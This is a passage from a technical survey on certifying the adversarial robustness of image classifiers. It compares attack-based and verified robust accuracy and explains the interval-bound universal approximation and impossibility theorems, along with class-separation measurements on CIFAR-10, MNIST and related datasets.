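The vulnerability term at 8/255 assumes that 42.48% is close to the adversarially trained network's true robust accuracy. If AutoAttack missed counterexamples for this network on m percent of the test images, the real difference in robustness could be as small as 6.46 − m points. An error on the certified network matters much less, because the proofs determine its true robust accuracy to within 0.61 points.

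Past attacks give good reason to suspect that some of the gap is real vulnerability. Tjeng and colleagues recall that Carlini and Wagner defeated several published defences in 2017 by writing a loss function for each one, and that Athalye and colleagues broke others in 2018 by getting around their obscured gradients. De Bartolomeis and colleagues caution that even AutoAttack might substantially underestimate the true robust error. However, networks trained with plain PGD have a better record, and Mao and colleagues attribute the popularity of these networks partly to their continued resistance to strong attacks.

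On small networks, we can measure real vulnerability directly, because an exact solver can find the counterexamples that an attack misses. The table shows results from Tjeng and colleagues, converted from error rates to accuracies in percent. The last column is the share of images that survived PGD but were vulnerable. The ranges are for CIFAR-10 networks where the solver ran out of time on a few images.

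| Network | Radius | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Survivors that were vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.1 | 90.97 | 90.26 | 0.8 |
| MNIST, certified training | 0.1 | 95.89 | 95.62 | 0.3 |
| MNIST, certified training | 0.2 | 90.46 | 89.32 | 1.3 |
| MNIST, certified training | 0.3 | 77.30 | 74.21 | 4.0 |
| MNIST, certified training | 0.4 | 60.78 | 51.02 | 16.1 |
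| CIFAR-10, certified training | 2/255 | 51.77 | 49.80–50.16 | 3.1–3.8 |
| CIFAR-10, certified training | 8/255 | 23.48 | 22.40–22.71 | 3.3–4.6 |

PGD's estimates of robust accuracy were nearly right at small radii but almost ten points too high at radius 0.4 on MNIST. AutoAttack's errors could explain away the whole vulnerability term on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 only if it missed adversarial examples for 15% of the images that survive it. Plain PGD, a weaker attack, missed them for that large a share of its survivors only in the most extreme row of the table, and for at most 4.6% on the CIFAR-10 networks.

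All but one of those networks had certified training, which may make them easier to attack thoroughly. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and each unstable neuron adds boundaries between pieces that can trap an attack at a local peak. On MNIST at radius 0.1, Mao and colleagues found about a third as many unstable neurons in the IBP network as in the one adversarially trained with EDAC. The *Clip-and-Verify* results are useful here because they cover networks trained only with attacks. For CNN-A-Adv, 50% of images survive attack, and at most 1.5 percentage points of those can be vulnerable, or 3% of the surviving images. For the larger CNN-B-Adv, the proofs only guarantee that this share is below 21%.

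Attacks are most likely to miss a counterexample when the smallest successful perturbation is close to the full radius. Tjeng and colleagues sorted vulnerable MNIST images by the size of that perturbation and ran PGD once on each from a random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when a small perturbation was enough, but its success rate fell sharply near the permitted limit. They attribute this to PGD needing a starting point from which gradient ascent leads to a counterexample, since such points are scarce when the counterexamples lie near the edge of the box. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many of its counterexamples as possible near the limit, so that it looks robust under PGD but is still vulnerable.

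Attack results can rank networks in the wrong order. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) compared PGD with exact verification on networks whose weights and activations take only two values. Training with larger perturbations raised the exact robust accuracy at a fixed test radius but lowered the accuracy under PGD. PGD is poorly suited to binarized networks because step functions have no useful gradient, so the result may not generalize to ordinary ReLU networks under AutoAttack.

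The vulnerability term at 8/255 is probably mostly real, though nobody has proved it. An error of one or two points in the adversarially trained network's attacked accuracy would be unsurprising and would leave most of the term intact. The case is somewhat weaker at 2/255, where the term would disappear if 6.5% of the images that survived AutoAttack had adversarial examples it missed.

### What more verification time buys

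Giving the verifier more time can only shrink the proof term, and for certified networks most of the benefit comes early. Kaulen and colleagues compared a limit of 1,000 seconds per image with shorter limits. For each limit they found the Pareto front, the set of trained networks that no other network matches or beats on both clean and certified accuracy. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds left the fronts on CIFAR-10 unchanged. At 2/255, it reduced total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. On TinyImageNet, they needed 250 seconds to keep the same fronts.

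Some images may still have needed the longer time limit, but too few to change which networks came out best. Trying fewer training settings worsened the fronts considerably more than shortening the time limit did. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the field should train networks that take little compute to verify, instead of raising time limits to certify a few more images.

Kaulen and colleagues used a leading verifier, so an outdated tool doesn't explain the images that remain. Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines optimized CROWN bounds with branch and bound on a GPU. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks it first among the 13 tools listed. Combining verifiers can still help, because different verifiers fail on different images. For one MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver timed out on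 372 images that an older semidefinite method had certified.

Even unlimited time would leave a few images in dispute because of rounding. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. If two class scores are almost equal at some point in the box, the order of the additions can decide which one is higher. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so the judges could in principle have accepted both a proof of robustness and a counterexample to it. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the perturbed input to lie strictly inside the box and checked every output with the same software. If the output met the condition for a counterexample only to within 0.0001, the tool received full points, but the organisers did not count its answer as a refutation of another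 tool's proof.

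## Do accurate networks that intervals can certify exist?

Most of the gap at 8/255 exists because the certified network is a worse classifier, not because proofs are missing. This loss of accuracy is not inevitable in principle, because accurate networks with tight interval bounds exist. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved that for any continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as we like and has IBP bounds as close as we like to the function's true range. But the networks in the proof are far too large to build for images, and the proof gives no way to train smaller ones.

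### The theorem

Take a continuous function f on a compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and choose any error δ greater than 0. Then there is a finite ReLU network n such that, for every box B inside the set,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n♯(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

Here l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B, and n♯(B) is the interval that IBP computes for the network. Both IBP bounds are therefore within δ of the true ones. The same network must satisfy this for every box. The triangle relaxation is at least as tight as IBP, so it certifies at least as much on the same network.

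Cybenko proved an early version of the classical universal approximation theorem in 1989, as did Hornik and colleagues. The theorem guarantees a network whose output is within δ of f(x) at every x, but it covers only single points. A point is a box of zero width, so the interval theorem implies the classical one. The classical theorem does not imply the interval one, because IBP bounds depend on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. Baader and colleagues show this with two networks that exactly compute the same ramp, which equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0 after that. For inputs between 0 and 1, IBP returns [0, 1.5] for one network and the correct [0, 1] for the other.

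Two formulas for the same ramp show how this happens:

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x between 0 and 2, IBP gives a range of [−1, 2] for the sum, in which x reaches the output by two routes. For the nested version, in which x has only one route, IBP gives the exact range, [0, 1].

### The construction, with an example

The proof shows how to build the network. Baader and colleagues illustrate it with f(x) = −x³ + 3x for x between −2 and 2, using a tolerance of δ = 1.6. The function falls from 2 at x = −2 to −2 at x = −1, rises to 2 at x = 1, and falls back to −2 at x = 2.

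We divide the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. In this example, that gives five slices of height 0.8, with edges at −2, −1.2, −0.4, 0.4, 1.2 and 2. At any point, f equals −2 plus the total height it fills across the slices. At x = 0, where f is 0, the bottom two slices are full, the third is half full and the top two are empty.

The construction replaces each slice with 0.8 times a switch, a small network with outputs between 0 and 1. IBP must give exactly 1 for the switch on any box where f stays at least 0.8 above the top of the slice, and exactly 0 on any box where f stays at least 0.8 below the bottom. On other boxes, IBP may give any bounds between 0 and 1. The complete network is −2 plus 0.8 times the sum of the five switches.

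**Bumps.** Each switch consists of bumps placed on a grid. The grid must be so fine that f changes by at most 0.8 from one grid point to the next. The slope of this f is never steeper than 9, so a spacing of 1/12 is enough. The bump for a grid interval [p, q] is

ReLU( min( cap(48(x − p) + 1), cap(48(q − x) + 1) ) ),

where cap(z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − z) cuts off values above 1. The bump equals 1 on [p, q] and falls to 0 within 1/48 of either end, a quarter of a grid step. Four ReLUs compute the minimum:

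min(a, b) = ½ [ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a)].

To assemble the switch for each slice, we place a bump on the smallest grid interval containing each box on which f stays at least 0.8 above the top of the slice. The switch is the sum of these bumps, capped at 1.

The bumps need many different widths. One bump per grid cell is enough to approximate f at single points, but not to get tight IBP bounds on larger boxes. If a box covers three cells, part of it lies outside each cell, so IBP gives [0, 1] for each of the three bumps. The lower bound for their sum is then 0, although at least one bump is on at every point of the box. A wide bump over all three cells fixes this, since its IBP bounds on the box are exactly [1, 1].

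### Why the errors do not accumulate

IBP loses precision mainly at the minimum operation in a bump, because the operation combines quantities that all depend on the same x. The bump's steep sides make up for this. At the first grid point outside [p, q], one of the two capped expressions has fallen from 1 to −3. Even if the IBP upper bound on the other is 1, the bound on the minimum is at most (1 − 3)/2 = −1, which the final ReLU turns into exactly 0. With m inputs, the minimum has 2m arguments and takes several layers, so the sides must be steeper, roughly in proportion to m.

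IBP can still be imprecise when a box straddles the edge of a bump, and a sum of many such bumps may have a very high upper bound. The cap lowers that bound to 1. An uncertain switch can therefore add an error of at most one slice height, however many bumps it contains.

Only a few switches can cause error. On a given box, switches for slices well below the minimum of f are exactly 1, and those for slices well above the maximum are exactly 0. Slices well inside the range of f are empty at some points of the box and full at others, so [0, 1] is the correct interval for their switches. Error can come only from slices near the minimum or maximum, with at most two contributing at each end. Two slice heights add up to δ, so the error at each end is at most δ. A smaller δ requires more slices, but at most two at each end still cause error.

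For x between −0.1 and 0.1, the example function f stays between about −0.3 and 0.3, so the bottom switch is certainly on and the top one certainly off. Even if the other three are completely uncertain, the IBP bounds are no wider than [−1.2, 1.2]. For x between −1 and 1, the true range is [−2, 2], and Baader and colleagues obtain [−2, 1.2]. The upper bound is too low because the top switch never turns on, which would require f to rise 0.8 above its maximum. Both results are within the tolerance of 1.6.

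### How many neurons it takes

A bump in m dimensions uses 10m − 3 ReLUs: 2m for the caps, four for each of the 2m − 1 pairwise minimums, and one at the end. The larger problem is the number of bumps. A grid with M steps along each axis has (M + 1)(M + 2)/2 intervals per axis, counting single points, and so ((M + 1)(M + 2)/2)^m boxes. Halving δ doubles the number of slices and roughly quadruples the number of intervals per axis, so the number of possible bumps grows by a factor of about 2 · 4^m.

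In one dimension, most of these bumps are unnecessary. The example grid has 1,225 intervals, but a bump on a long interval also covers every shorter one inside it. Keeping only the longest intervals leaves at most two per slice, so eight bumps with 56 ReLUs are enough. This helps much less in many dimensions. If the region where f is high has a slanted edge, a different largest box touches the edge at each grid point along it, and the number of such points still grows exponentially with m. For a CIFAR-10 image, m is 3,072, so even a grid with three points per axis contains 6^3072 boxes, or about 10^2390.

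Baader and colleagues proved that accurate networks certifiable with interval bounds exist, but left open how large they must be. A much smaller network might have equally good interval bounds, but their proof does not provide one.

### Other activation functions and a shallower network

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to most common activation functions, including the sigmoid, tanh and softplus. The activation only has to be a nondecreasing function that levels off on both sides, or one from which such a function can be built. ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there. Compressing such a function enough horizontally makes it close to a step.

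Their bump is simpler. For each of the m inputs, the difference of two shifted steps is close to 1 if the input lies in the right interval and close to 0 if it is well outside. The network adds up these differences and applies one more step, which switches on only if all of them are close to 1. This takes 2m + 1 units in two layers. With ReLUs, it takes 4m + 2 neurons in four layers, while the depth of the earlier bump grows with the logarithm of m. A sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, so they use thinner slices, of height δ/3, to absorb the extra error.

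For a CIFAR-10 image, the new design reduces each bump from 30,717 ReLUs to 12,290. The number of bumps remains exponential.

The proofs above assume exact real numbers and can require weights too large for a computer's number format. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, proved a version for the rounded arithmetic that computers use. Their version is stronger in one respect, because the interval bounds equal the exact range of the rounded target function on every box, with no error δ. It holds even if the activation function returns its input unchanged, because rounding already makes floating-point addition and multiplication nonlinear. The result removes a technical objection to the existence theorem, but it does not show that the networks can be small.

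### Why building such networks is hard

Wang and colleagues also asked whether there is an efficient way to build interval-certifiable networks. They studied the easier task of finding a network's lowest and highest outputs over all inputs, to within an error δ, when its inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. They proved that this task is NP-hard for any δ below ½. If δ is at least ½, the task is trivial, because answering ½ for both is always accurate enough.

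The proof encodes 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, as a network. In 3SAT, each clause lists three conditions, such as "A is true" or "B is false", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables meets at least one condition in every clause. The network has one input per variable and computes "not x" as 1 − x. A step-like unit checks each clause, and a final unit checks that every clause holds. If such an assignment exists, the network's maximum output is above ½ + δ; otherwise it is at most ½ − δ. Estimating the maximum to within δ therefore shows whether such an assignment exists.

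Running IBP once on an interval-certifiable copy of the network would give that estimate. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can turn every network into a copy with interval bounds this accurate. Wang and colleagues conclude that constructing a provably robust network is hard even when starting from a robust one.

The theorem limits algorithms for finding such networks, but small ones may still exist. It also covers the worst case, which here means networks that encode logic puzzles, and trained image classifiers may be easier. Certified training only needs a network that classifies well and has good enough bounds around real images, rather than one that copies a given network on every possible box.

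### From functions to classifiers

A classifier can be certified with looser bounds if its scores are clearly separated. Suppose a two-class network predicts one class when its output is below 0.5 and the other class otherwise, and its output stays at least 0.1 away from 0.5 on the boxes around a set of images. An interval-certifiable approximation with δ = 0.05 makes the same predictions on these images. If the original output is at most 0.4 on a box, the IBP upper bound for the new network is at most 0.45, which certifies the image. Wang and colleagues prove this for any classifier that is robust on the images and has such a margin.

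More classes complicate the argument, because the logits of two classes can have overlapping ranges even if one is always higher than the other. To handle this, Wang and colleagues set every score except the winner's to zero before they approximate the function. They treat the result as continuous in their proof, but it jumps wherever two classes tie. A small change fixes this. Each class instead gets the amount by which its score exceeds the best rival score, or zero if it doesn't, which makes the function continuous. On a robust image's box, the correct class then has a positive score and every other class has zero, so a δ below half the smallest of these positive scores is enough.

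On CIFAR-10, this means that some other network makes the same predictions as the adversarially trained CNN7 on the test images, and IBP alone certifies that network on every image where CNN7 is truly robust. The same holds for the leading WideResNet on RobustBench. So for any fixed set of images and fixed radius, the imprecision of intervals does not keep certified accuracy below what robust networks achieve. But the margin is essential, because Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that no ReLU network lets IBP certify even three points at every radius below the one at which their boxes touch.

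Mirman and colleagues write that the existence and convergence results "do not explain, and even contradict" the gap in practice. But the gap would contradict the existence theorem only if researchers could search all networks of any size. Baader and colleagues infer that when we fail to find a certifiable network, either the network lacked capacity or the optimizer failed. That is right for a fixed set of images. For test accuracy, a third explanation is that training succeeds on the training images but the result does not carry over to new ones.

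### Size and unseen images

Certifying a fixed list of images does not take an exponentially large network. We can put one bump over the box around each CIFAR-10 training image and let each class score be the sum of its bumps. If boxes from different classes do not touch, sufficiently steep bumps let IBP certify every training image. With 50,000 images and 12,290 ReLUs per bump, this takes about 614 million ReLUs. The network would be useless as a classifier, because all its scores are zero for a new image far from the training images.

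Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, prove that this difference between stored and new images can be very large. They study true robustness, without requiring a certificate. If two classes are well separated, a ReLU network can be robust on N training points in d dimensions with a number of parameters that grows roughly as N · d, but it may need a number exponential in d to have low robust error on new points. This holds even if a flat boundary separates the classes and the perturbation radius is arbitrarily small. If the data lie on a surface of lower dimension k, the necessary size is exponential in k instead.

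This lower bound applies to any robust network, whether interval-certified or adversarially trained, so it cannot by itself explain why certified networks do worse. It is also a worst-case result. The leading WideResNet keeps most of its accuracy under attack on unseen CIFAR-10 images, so unless the attacks greatly overestimate its robustness, these images are much easier than the worst case. To explain the gap by size, we would need to know how much larger a network must be for IBP to certify it than for it to be merely robust on the same kind of data. Neither the existence proofs nor the bound of Li and colleagues provides that comparison.

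### Does IBP training find such a network?

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, gave the first proof that IBP training can succeed. The proof covers a two-class ReLU network with one hidden layer. The weights start at random, and gradient descent with infinitely small steps trains only the hidden layer. The proof also assumes that no two training inputs are multiples of each other, even after perturbation. If the perturbation radius is small enough and the hidden layer is wide enough, then with high probability the IBP loss falls until IBP certifies every training example.

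The theorem covers only very small radii. With d input values and n training examples, the largest radius it covers shrinks at least as fast as 1/(d^2.5 n³), apart from factors that depend on the data and the required probability of success. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and 10,000 examples, d^2.5 n³ is about 1.7 × 10^19, so the theorem is very unlikely to cover a radius of 0.1 or any other radius in practical use. Above the limit, the proof gives no guarantee at any width. Comparable theorems for ordinary training require only a wide enough network.

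Wang, Shi and colleagues also trained networks of this kind to tell the digits 2 and 5 apart. At a radius of 0.04, the IBP training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons. At larger radii, it ended near 50%, no better than guessing. These failures fit the theorem, but they do not show that IBP training must fail at such radii. The networks had only one hidden layer, and the experiments kept the radius fixed, whereas practitioners usually increase it gradually from zero. With deeper networks and training methods that build on IBP, Mao and colleagues certified most test images of all ten digits at a radius of 0.3.

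We can therefore conclude almost nothing from convergence theory about the networks in the CIFAR-10 comparisons, which are deeper and trained at much larger radii than the theorem allows. The later paper *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) analyzes a different obstacle, the capacity that networks lose when training makes their interval bounds tight. Versions of its proofs have now been checked in the proof assistant Lean.

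## Which tasks can interval bounds never fully certify?

Interval bounds can fail on very small tasks. Take three points on a line, with the outer two in one class and the middle one in the other. No ReLU network lets IBP certify all three at every radius up to the one at which their boxes touch. This result probably doesn't explain why provable networks lag in practice, though Mirman and colleagues, who proved it, think it does. The obstacle disappears at any fixed smaller radius, and image benchmarks use radii small enough that boxes from different classes do not touch.

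### Three points on a line

The points are −2, 0 and 2, with labels −1, +1 and −1. The network outputs a single score, whose sign is the predicted label. In one dimension, the box of radius r around a point is an interval. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so their intervals are separate for r below 1 and touch at r = 1.

A network with two hidden neurons is truly robust at every radius below 1:

score(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 1 − |x|.

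The score is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside that range. At the two outer points, IBP gives the exact range, from −1 − r to −1 + r, which is negative as long as r is below 1. But around 0 it gives

[1 − 2r, 1], whereas the true range is [1 − r, 1].

IBP therefore certifies the middle point only for r below 0.5. At r = 0.8, the lowest true score is 0.2, but the IBP lower bound is −0.6. As with |x|, the bound is loose because IBP's bounds allow both hidden neurons to be large at once, although one of them is zero for every input.

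Mirman and colleagues prove that no network can avoid this error completely, whatever its size or architecture. Three points is the smallest number for which this happens. With two points of opposite labels, in any number of dimensions, we can pick the coordinate in which they differ most and put a threshold halfway between their values. IBP is exact for that classifier and certifies both points until their boxes touch.

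### Why no network succeeds

Suppose IBP certified some network on all three points at every radius below 1. The network's score would be positive everywhere between −1 and 1, and negative just outside. A ReLU network is continuous, so its score would have to be exactly 0 at −1 and 1.

The proof then uses a more general theorem about inputs that share an output. If a network gives the same output c at several inputs, the smallest box containing those inputs has a smaller box strictly inside it whose IBP bounds include c. Here the inputs are −1 and 1, and c is 0, so IBP cannot exclude a score of 0 on some interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1. Let r be the larger of |a| and |b|, which is less than 1. The interval [−r, r] contains [a, b], and IBP bounds never get tighter when the input box grows. IBP therefore fails to certify the middle point at radius r, which contradicts the assumption.

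Mirman and colleagues prove the general theorem by induction over the basic operations that make up a network. Two different inputs can end up with the same output only if some operation merges them. Apart from constants, which ignore their input, only addition and ReLU can do so:

- An addition merges pairs of numbers that have the same sum. The centre of the smallest box around those pairs has that sum too, so a box containing only the centre is enough to produce it.
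- A ReLU merges inputs that are zero or negative, and it also sends every number between them to zero.

A second lemma traces the smaller box back to the input. It states that for any box strictly inside the range of a layer's outputs, some box strictly inside the layer's input region has IBP bounds that cover the first box.

The network for 1 − |x| illustrates these steps. The inputs 1 and −1 give the hidden values (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both add up to 1 and so give a score of 0. The centre of the box around these hidden values is (½, ½), which also gives a score of 0, although no input produces it. For the input interval [−½, ½], the IBP bounds on each hidden neuron are [0, ½]. These bounds include (½, ½), so IBP cannot rule out a score of 0 at radius 0.5, where certification failed above.

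Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2022) summarise the theorem too broadly in *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness*, the journal version of the paper, when they say that interval analysis cannot be precise everywhere for non-invertible functions. A function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat is non-invertible, yet some networks compute it with exact IBP bounds. Baader and colleagues prove in their 2023 paper on expressivity that such networks exist for every monotone piecewise linear function of one variable, meaning one that never falls or never rises.

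In one dimension, the problem arises for exactly the functions that are not monotonic. Such a function takes some value at two points and stays strictly above or below it in between, so the three-point argument applies. The three-point task requires the score to rise and then fall, but a task with one threshold does not.

### A fixed radius below 1

The impossibility depends on asking one network to work at every radius below 1. If we fix a radius first, a network with four ReLUs is enough. Baader and colleagues use two ReLUs, one after the other, to build a step that rises from 0 to 2 between x = p and x = q:

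step(x) = 2 − ReLU(2 − (2/(q − p)) · ReLU(x − p)).

The inner ReLU cuts off everything below the start of the step, the outer one cuts off everything above its top, and IBP gives exact bounds for the result. For a radius of 0.9, one step can rise between −1.1 and −0.9 and another between 0.9 and 1.1. The score is −1 plus the first step minus the second. Both steps are constant on each of the three intervals, so IBP gives scores of exactly −1, 1 and −1.

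This network is also robust at every radius below 1, but IBP certifies it only below 0.95. Between 0.95 and 1, the middle interval reaches into both steps, and IBP combines the lowest value of the first with the highest value of the second, although no single x produces both. Making the steps steeper narrows this gap but never eliminates it. For a design radius of 0.99, IBP certifies every radius below 0.995, but the slope of the steps rises from 10 to 100.

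The three-point theorem is consistent with the universal approximation theorem for interval bounds, which yields a certifiable copy of a classifier once the error δ is smaller than the classifier's margin. For 1 − |x|, the scores on boxes of radius r come within 1 − r of zero, so the margin is 1 − r. For every fixed r below 1, some positive δ is smaller than this margin, but the margin shrinks to zero as r approaches 1, so no single δ works for all radii.

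In the approximation paper, Baader and colleagues interpret their theorem as a guarantee that every network has an equally accurate counterpart, which intervals can certify as well as a complete verifier can certify the original. The three-point task shows that this guarantee needs a qualification, because a complete verifier can prove that 1 − |x| is robust at every radius below 1, but IBP cannot certify any single network at all of those radii. This limit does not matter for benchmarks, which test each network on a finite set of images at one fixed radius.

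### Networks with one hidden layer

Mirman and colleagues also prove a limit that applies at smaller radii, but only to networks with one hidden layer. They use the points 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels. At radius α, IBP cannot certify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of these points for any such network, where the brackets mean rounding up. This limit is 9 points at a radius of 0.5 and 25 points at a radius of 0.1. One hidden layer is always enough if the network only has to be robust, without IBP proving it. For any labelled points on a line, Mirman and colleagues construct such a network that is truly robust until the boxes touch.

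The limit exists because IBP's uncertainty builds up along the line. The score has to change by 2 between neighbouring points, so its slope must alternately reach at least 1 and at most −1, and each reversal needs more neurons. A ReLU that switches on as x increases stays on at every point further right, and IBP adds up the sizes of all active neurons' slopes, so opposite signs don't cancel. Neurons that switch on as x decreases cause the same problem on the left. With ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, the total at one end exceeds 2/α, which makes the IBP interval there wide enough to include zero.

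The theorem has a condition that matters more than it may seem: the score must be exactly 1 or −1 at each point. If scores may grow from point to point, one hidden layer can certify any number of points at any fixed radius below 1. For a radius of 0.5, start with

−1 + 4·ReLU(x − 3) − 30·ReLU(x − 5) + 200·ReLU(x − 7).

IBP gives −1 around the point 2, [1, 5] around 4, [−36, −2] around 6 and [12, 246] around 8, so all four signs are certain. We can extend this to any number of points. Each new neuron switches on midway between two points and contributes at least 1 − α times its weight on the next box, so a large enough weight always outweighs the uncertainty from earlier neurons. But the weights grow very quickly, so this would be useless in practice for a long row of points.

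Adding a second hidden layer removes the limit, even with scores of exactly 1 and −1. The network needs only one step between each pair of neighbouring points, with the steps alternately added and subtracted. The second layer caps each step, so a neuron that is still on adds no further uncertainty. Nine points at a radius of 0.5 need eight steps, or 16 ReLUs, and IBP is exact on all nine boxes. The networks in the CIFAR-10 comparisons have seven layers, so the one-layer limit does not apply to them.

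### How far apart are image classes?

The general theorem could still matter if images of different classes were so close that their boxes nearly touched. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close they are in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For every training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest difference in any single pixel value. Boxes around two images touch when the radius is half the distance between them.

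The table compares this touching radius for the closest pair in each dataset with the radii researchers use. For the datasets that Mao and colleagues tested, the last column repeats the gap they measured between adversarial and certified training, in percentage points.

| Dataset and radius | Smallest distance between classes | Touching radius | Radius used, as a share of touching radius | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
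| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 27% | 0.45 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 81% | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 7% | 8.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 30% | 7.07 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 67% | – |
| Restricted ImageNet, 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 6% | – |

Yang and colleagues left out a handful of images from SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and from Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine. SVHN, for example, contains the same image twice with different labels, so no classifier can get both right. Removing three of SVHN's 73,257 training images was enough to give the distance in the table.

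The closest pair of CIFAR-10 images from different classes differs by 54 brightness levels in at least one colour value, so their boxes would touch only at a radius of 27/255. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class is slightly larger, at 0.220 (about 56/255). The impossibility proof requires a box that touches boxes of another class on opposite sides, like the middle one of the three points, so a single pair of touching boxes would not be enough.

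CIFAR-100 leaves less room. It has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) included it when they repeated the measurement in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*. Its closest pair is only 0.067 apart, so a radius of 8/255 is about 94% of the touching radius. That pair is extreme, though, as the smallest distance between two classes averages 0.371 across pairs of classes.

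Yang and colleagues also prove that separated classes always allow a robust classifier. The classifier in their proof assigns each input to the class of the nearest known image. Inside a box of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 training image, the distance to the correct class is at most 8 brightness levels, and the distance to any other class is at least 54 − 8 = 46. The margin is therefore at least 38 levels, so the interval approximation theorem applies to these images at this radius.

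Ordinary architectures can be robust on these images too, at least under attack. Yang and colleagues trained networks directly on the test images, which shows what the networks can represent but not how well they generalize. A 40-layer WideResNet reached 99.99% attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 99.90% on SVHN. The experiment measured only attacked accuracy, so it does not show that IBP could certify a network of this size.

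### Separation does not make new images easy

These distances show that a robust classifier exists for a known set of images, but not that anyone can learn it from the training set. Park and colleagues tested the simplest way of using the distances, which is to give each test image the label of its nearest training image. Under the ℓ∞ distance this was wrong for about 82% of CIFAR-10 test images, hardly better than the 90% expected from guessing. (Their table labels the figures as accuracies, but their text treats them as error rates, which is the only plausible reading: the figure for CIFAR-100 is 95%.)

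The method fails because images of the same class can be further apart than images of different classes. In every dataset that Park and colleagues examined, some pairs within a class differed by the full brightness range in at least one pixel. They conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is inherent in the images, contrary to Yang and colleagues. The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that pixel distance is a poor guide to an image's class. Neural networks do not depend on pixel distance, and they classify most CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

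Class distance also doesn't fully predict how robust a trained network will be. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compares altered versions of MNIST that have the same average distance between classes. Robust accuracy was 91.3% on smoothed images, but 94.6% and 98.6% on two other versions.

### Does the theorem explain the gap?

Mirman and colleagues compare a certified accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10 with the clean accuracy of over 95% that ordinary networks reach. They write that they have explained this gap by showing that "non-trivial datasets can not be classified by interval-provable networks". The gap is wider than the one between certified and adversarial training, but the theorem explains neither, because it rules out certifying all radii up to the touching point, whereas the 60% was measured at one radius far below it.

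The pattern across datasets is also evidence against nearly touching boxes as the cause of the gap. If they were the cause, we would expect the largest gap on MNIST at radius 0.3, the measured case closest to the touching radius, but the gap there is far smaller than at either CIFAR-10 radius. This comparison is rough because MNIST is an easier dataset, but the gap doesn't grow with the radius on CIFAR-10 alone either.

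This explanation is even weaker because published certified accuracies usually come from branch and bound, not from IBP alone, and the theorem does not limit branch and bound. The theorem could therefore affect these results only indirectly, through training methods that use IBP in their loss.

Mirman and colleagues' theorem extends to other activation functions that never decrease, but not to the absolute value. A network that uses |x| as its activation can compute 1 − |x| with exact IBP bounds, so it solves the three-point task at every radius below 1. In their preliminary experiments, replacing ReLU with such activations made networks no easier to train or certify. The paper gives no figures, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that something other than the three-point obstacle was limiting those networks.

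A weaker version of their explanation may still be right. IBP loses precision whenever a score rises and falls again, and this can happen long before boxes touch. For example, IBP certifies only half of the true radius of the two-neuron network for 1 − |x|. Steeper steps recover most of that loss when the input is one-dimensional, but an image classifier has thousands of inputs and a limited number of neurons, and training has to find the right weights. The theorem gives no estimate of how much precision such a network must lose at a fixed radius.

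## Do tighter relaxations remove the limits?

Tighter relaxations remove the obstacle that stops IBP on the three-point task, but they have other limits once a function has two inputs. Baader and colleagues' 2023 paper on expressivity proves that no ReLU network can compute the larger of two numbers with exact triangle bounds on every box. Relaxations that treat neurons jointly can overcome this limit, but they also fail on some networks. These limits explain little of the measured gap because they concern exact bounds on every box, and certifying a classifier requires much less.

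### Functions of one variable

Baader and colleagues call the analysis of a network precise if, on every input box, the computed bounds equal the true minimum and maximum of the output. For each relaxation, they ask which functions can be computed by at least one network that the relaxation analyzes precisely, though its bounds may still be loose for other networks that compute the same function. They study continuous piecewise linear functions, which consist of finitely many straight pieces, because ReLU networks compute exactly these functions.

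In the table, "yes" means every function of that kind has a network with a precise analysis, and "no" means at least one does not. A convex function, such as |x|, has a slope that never decreases from left to right.

| Relaxation | Monotone, one variable | Convex, one variable | Any, one variable | Any, several variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepPoly | yes | yes | open | no |
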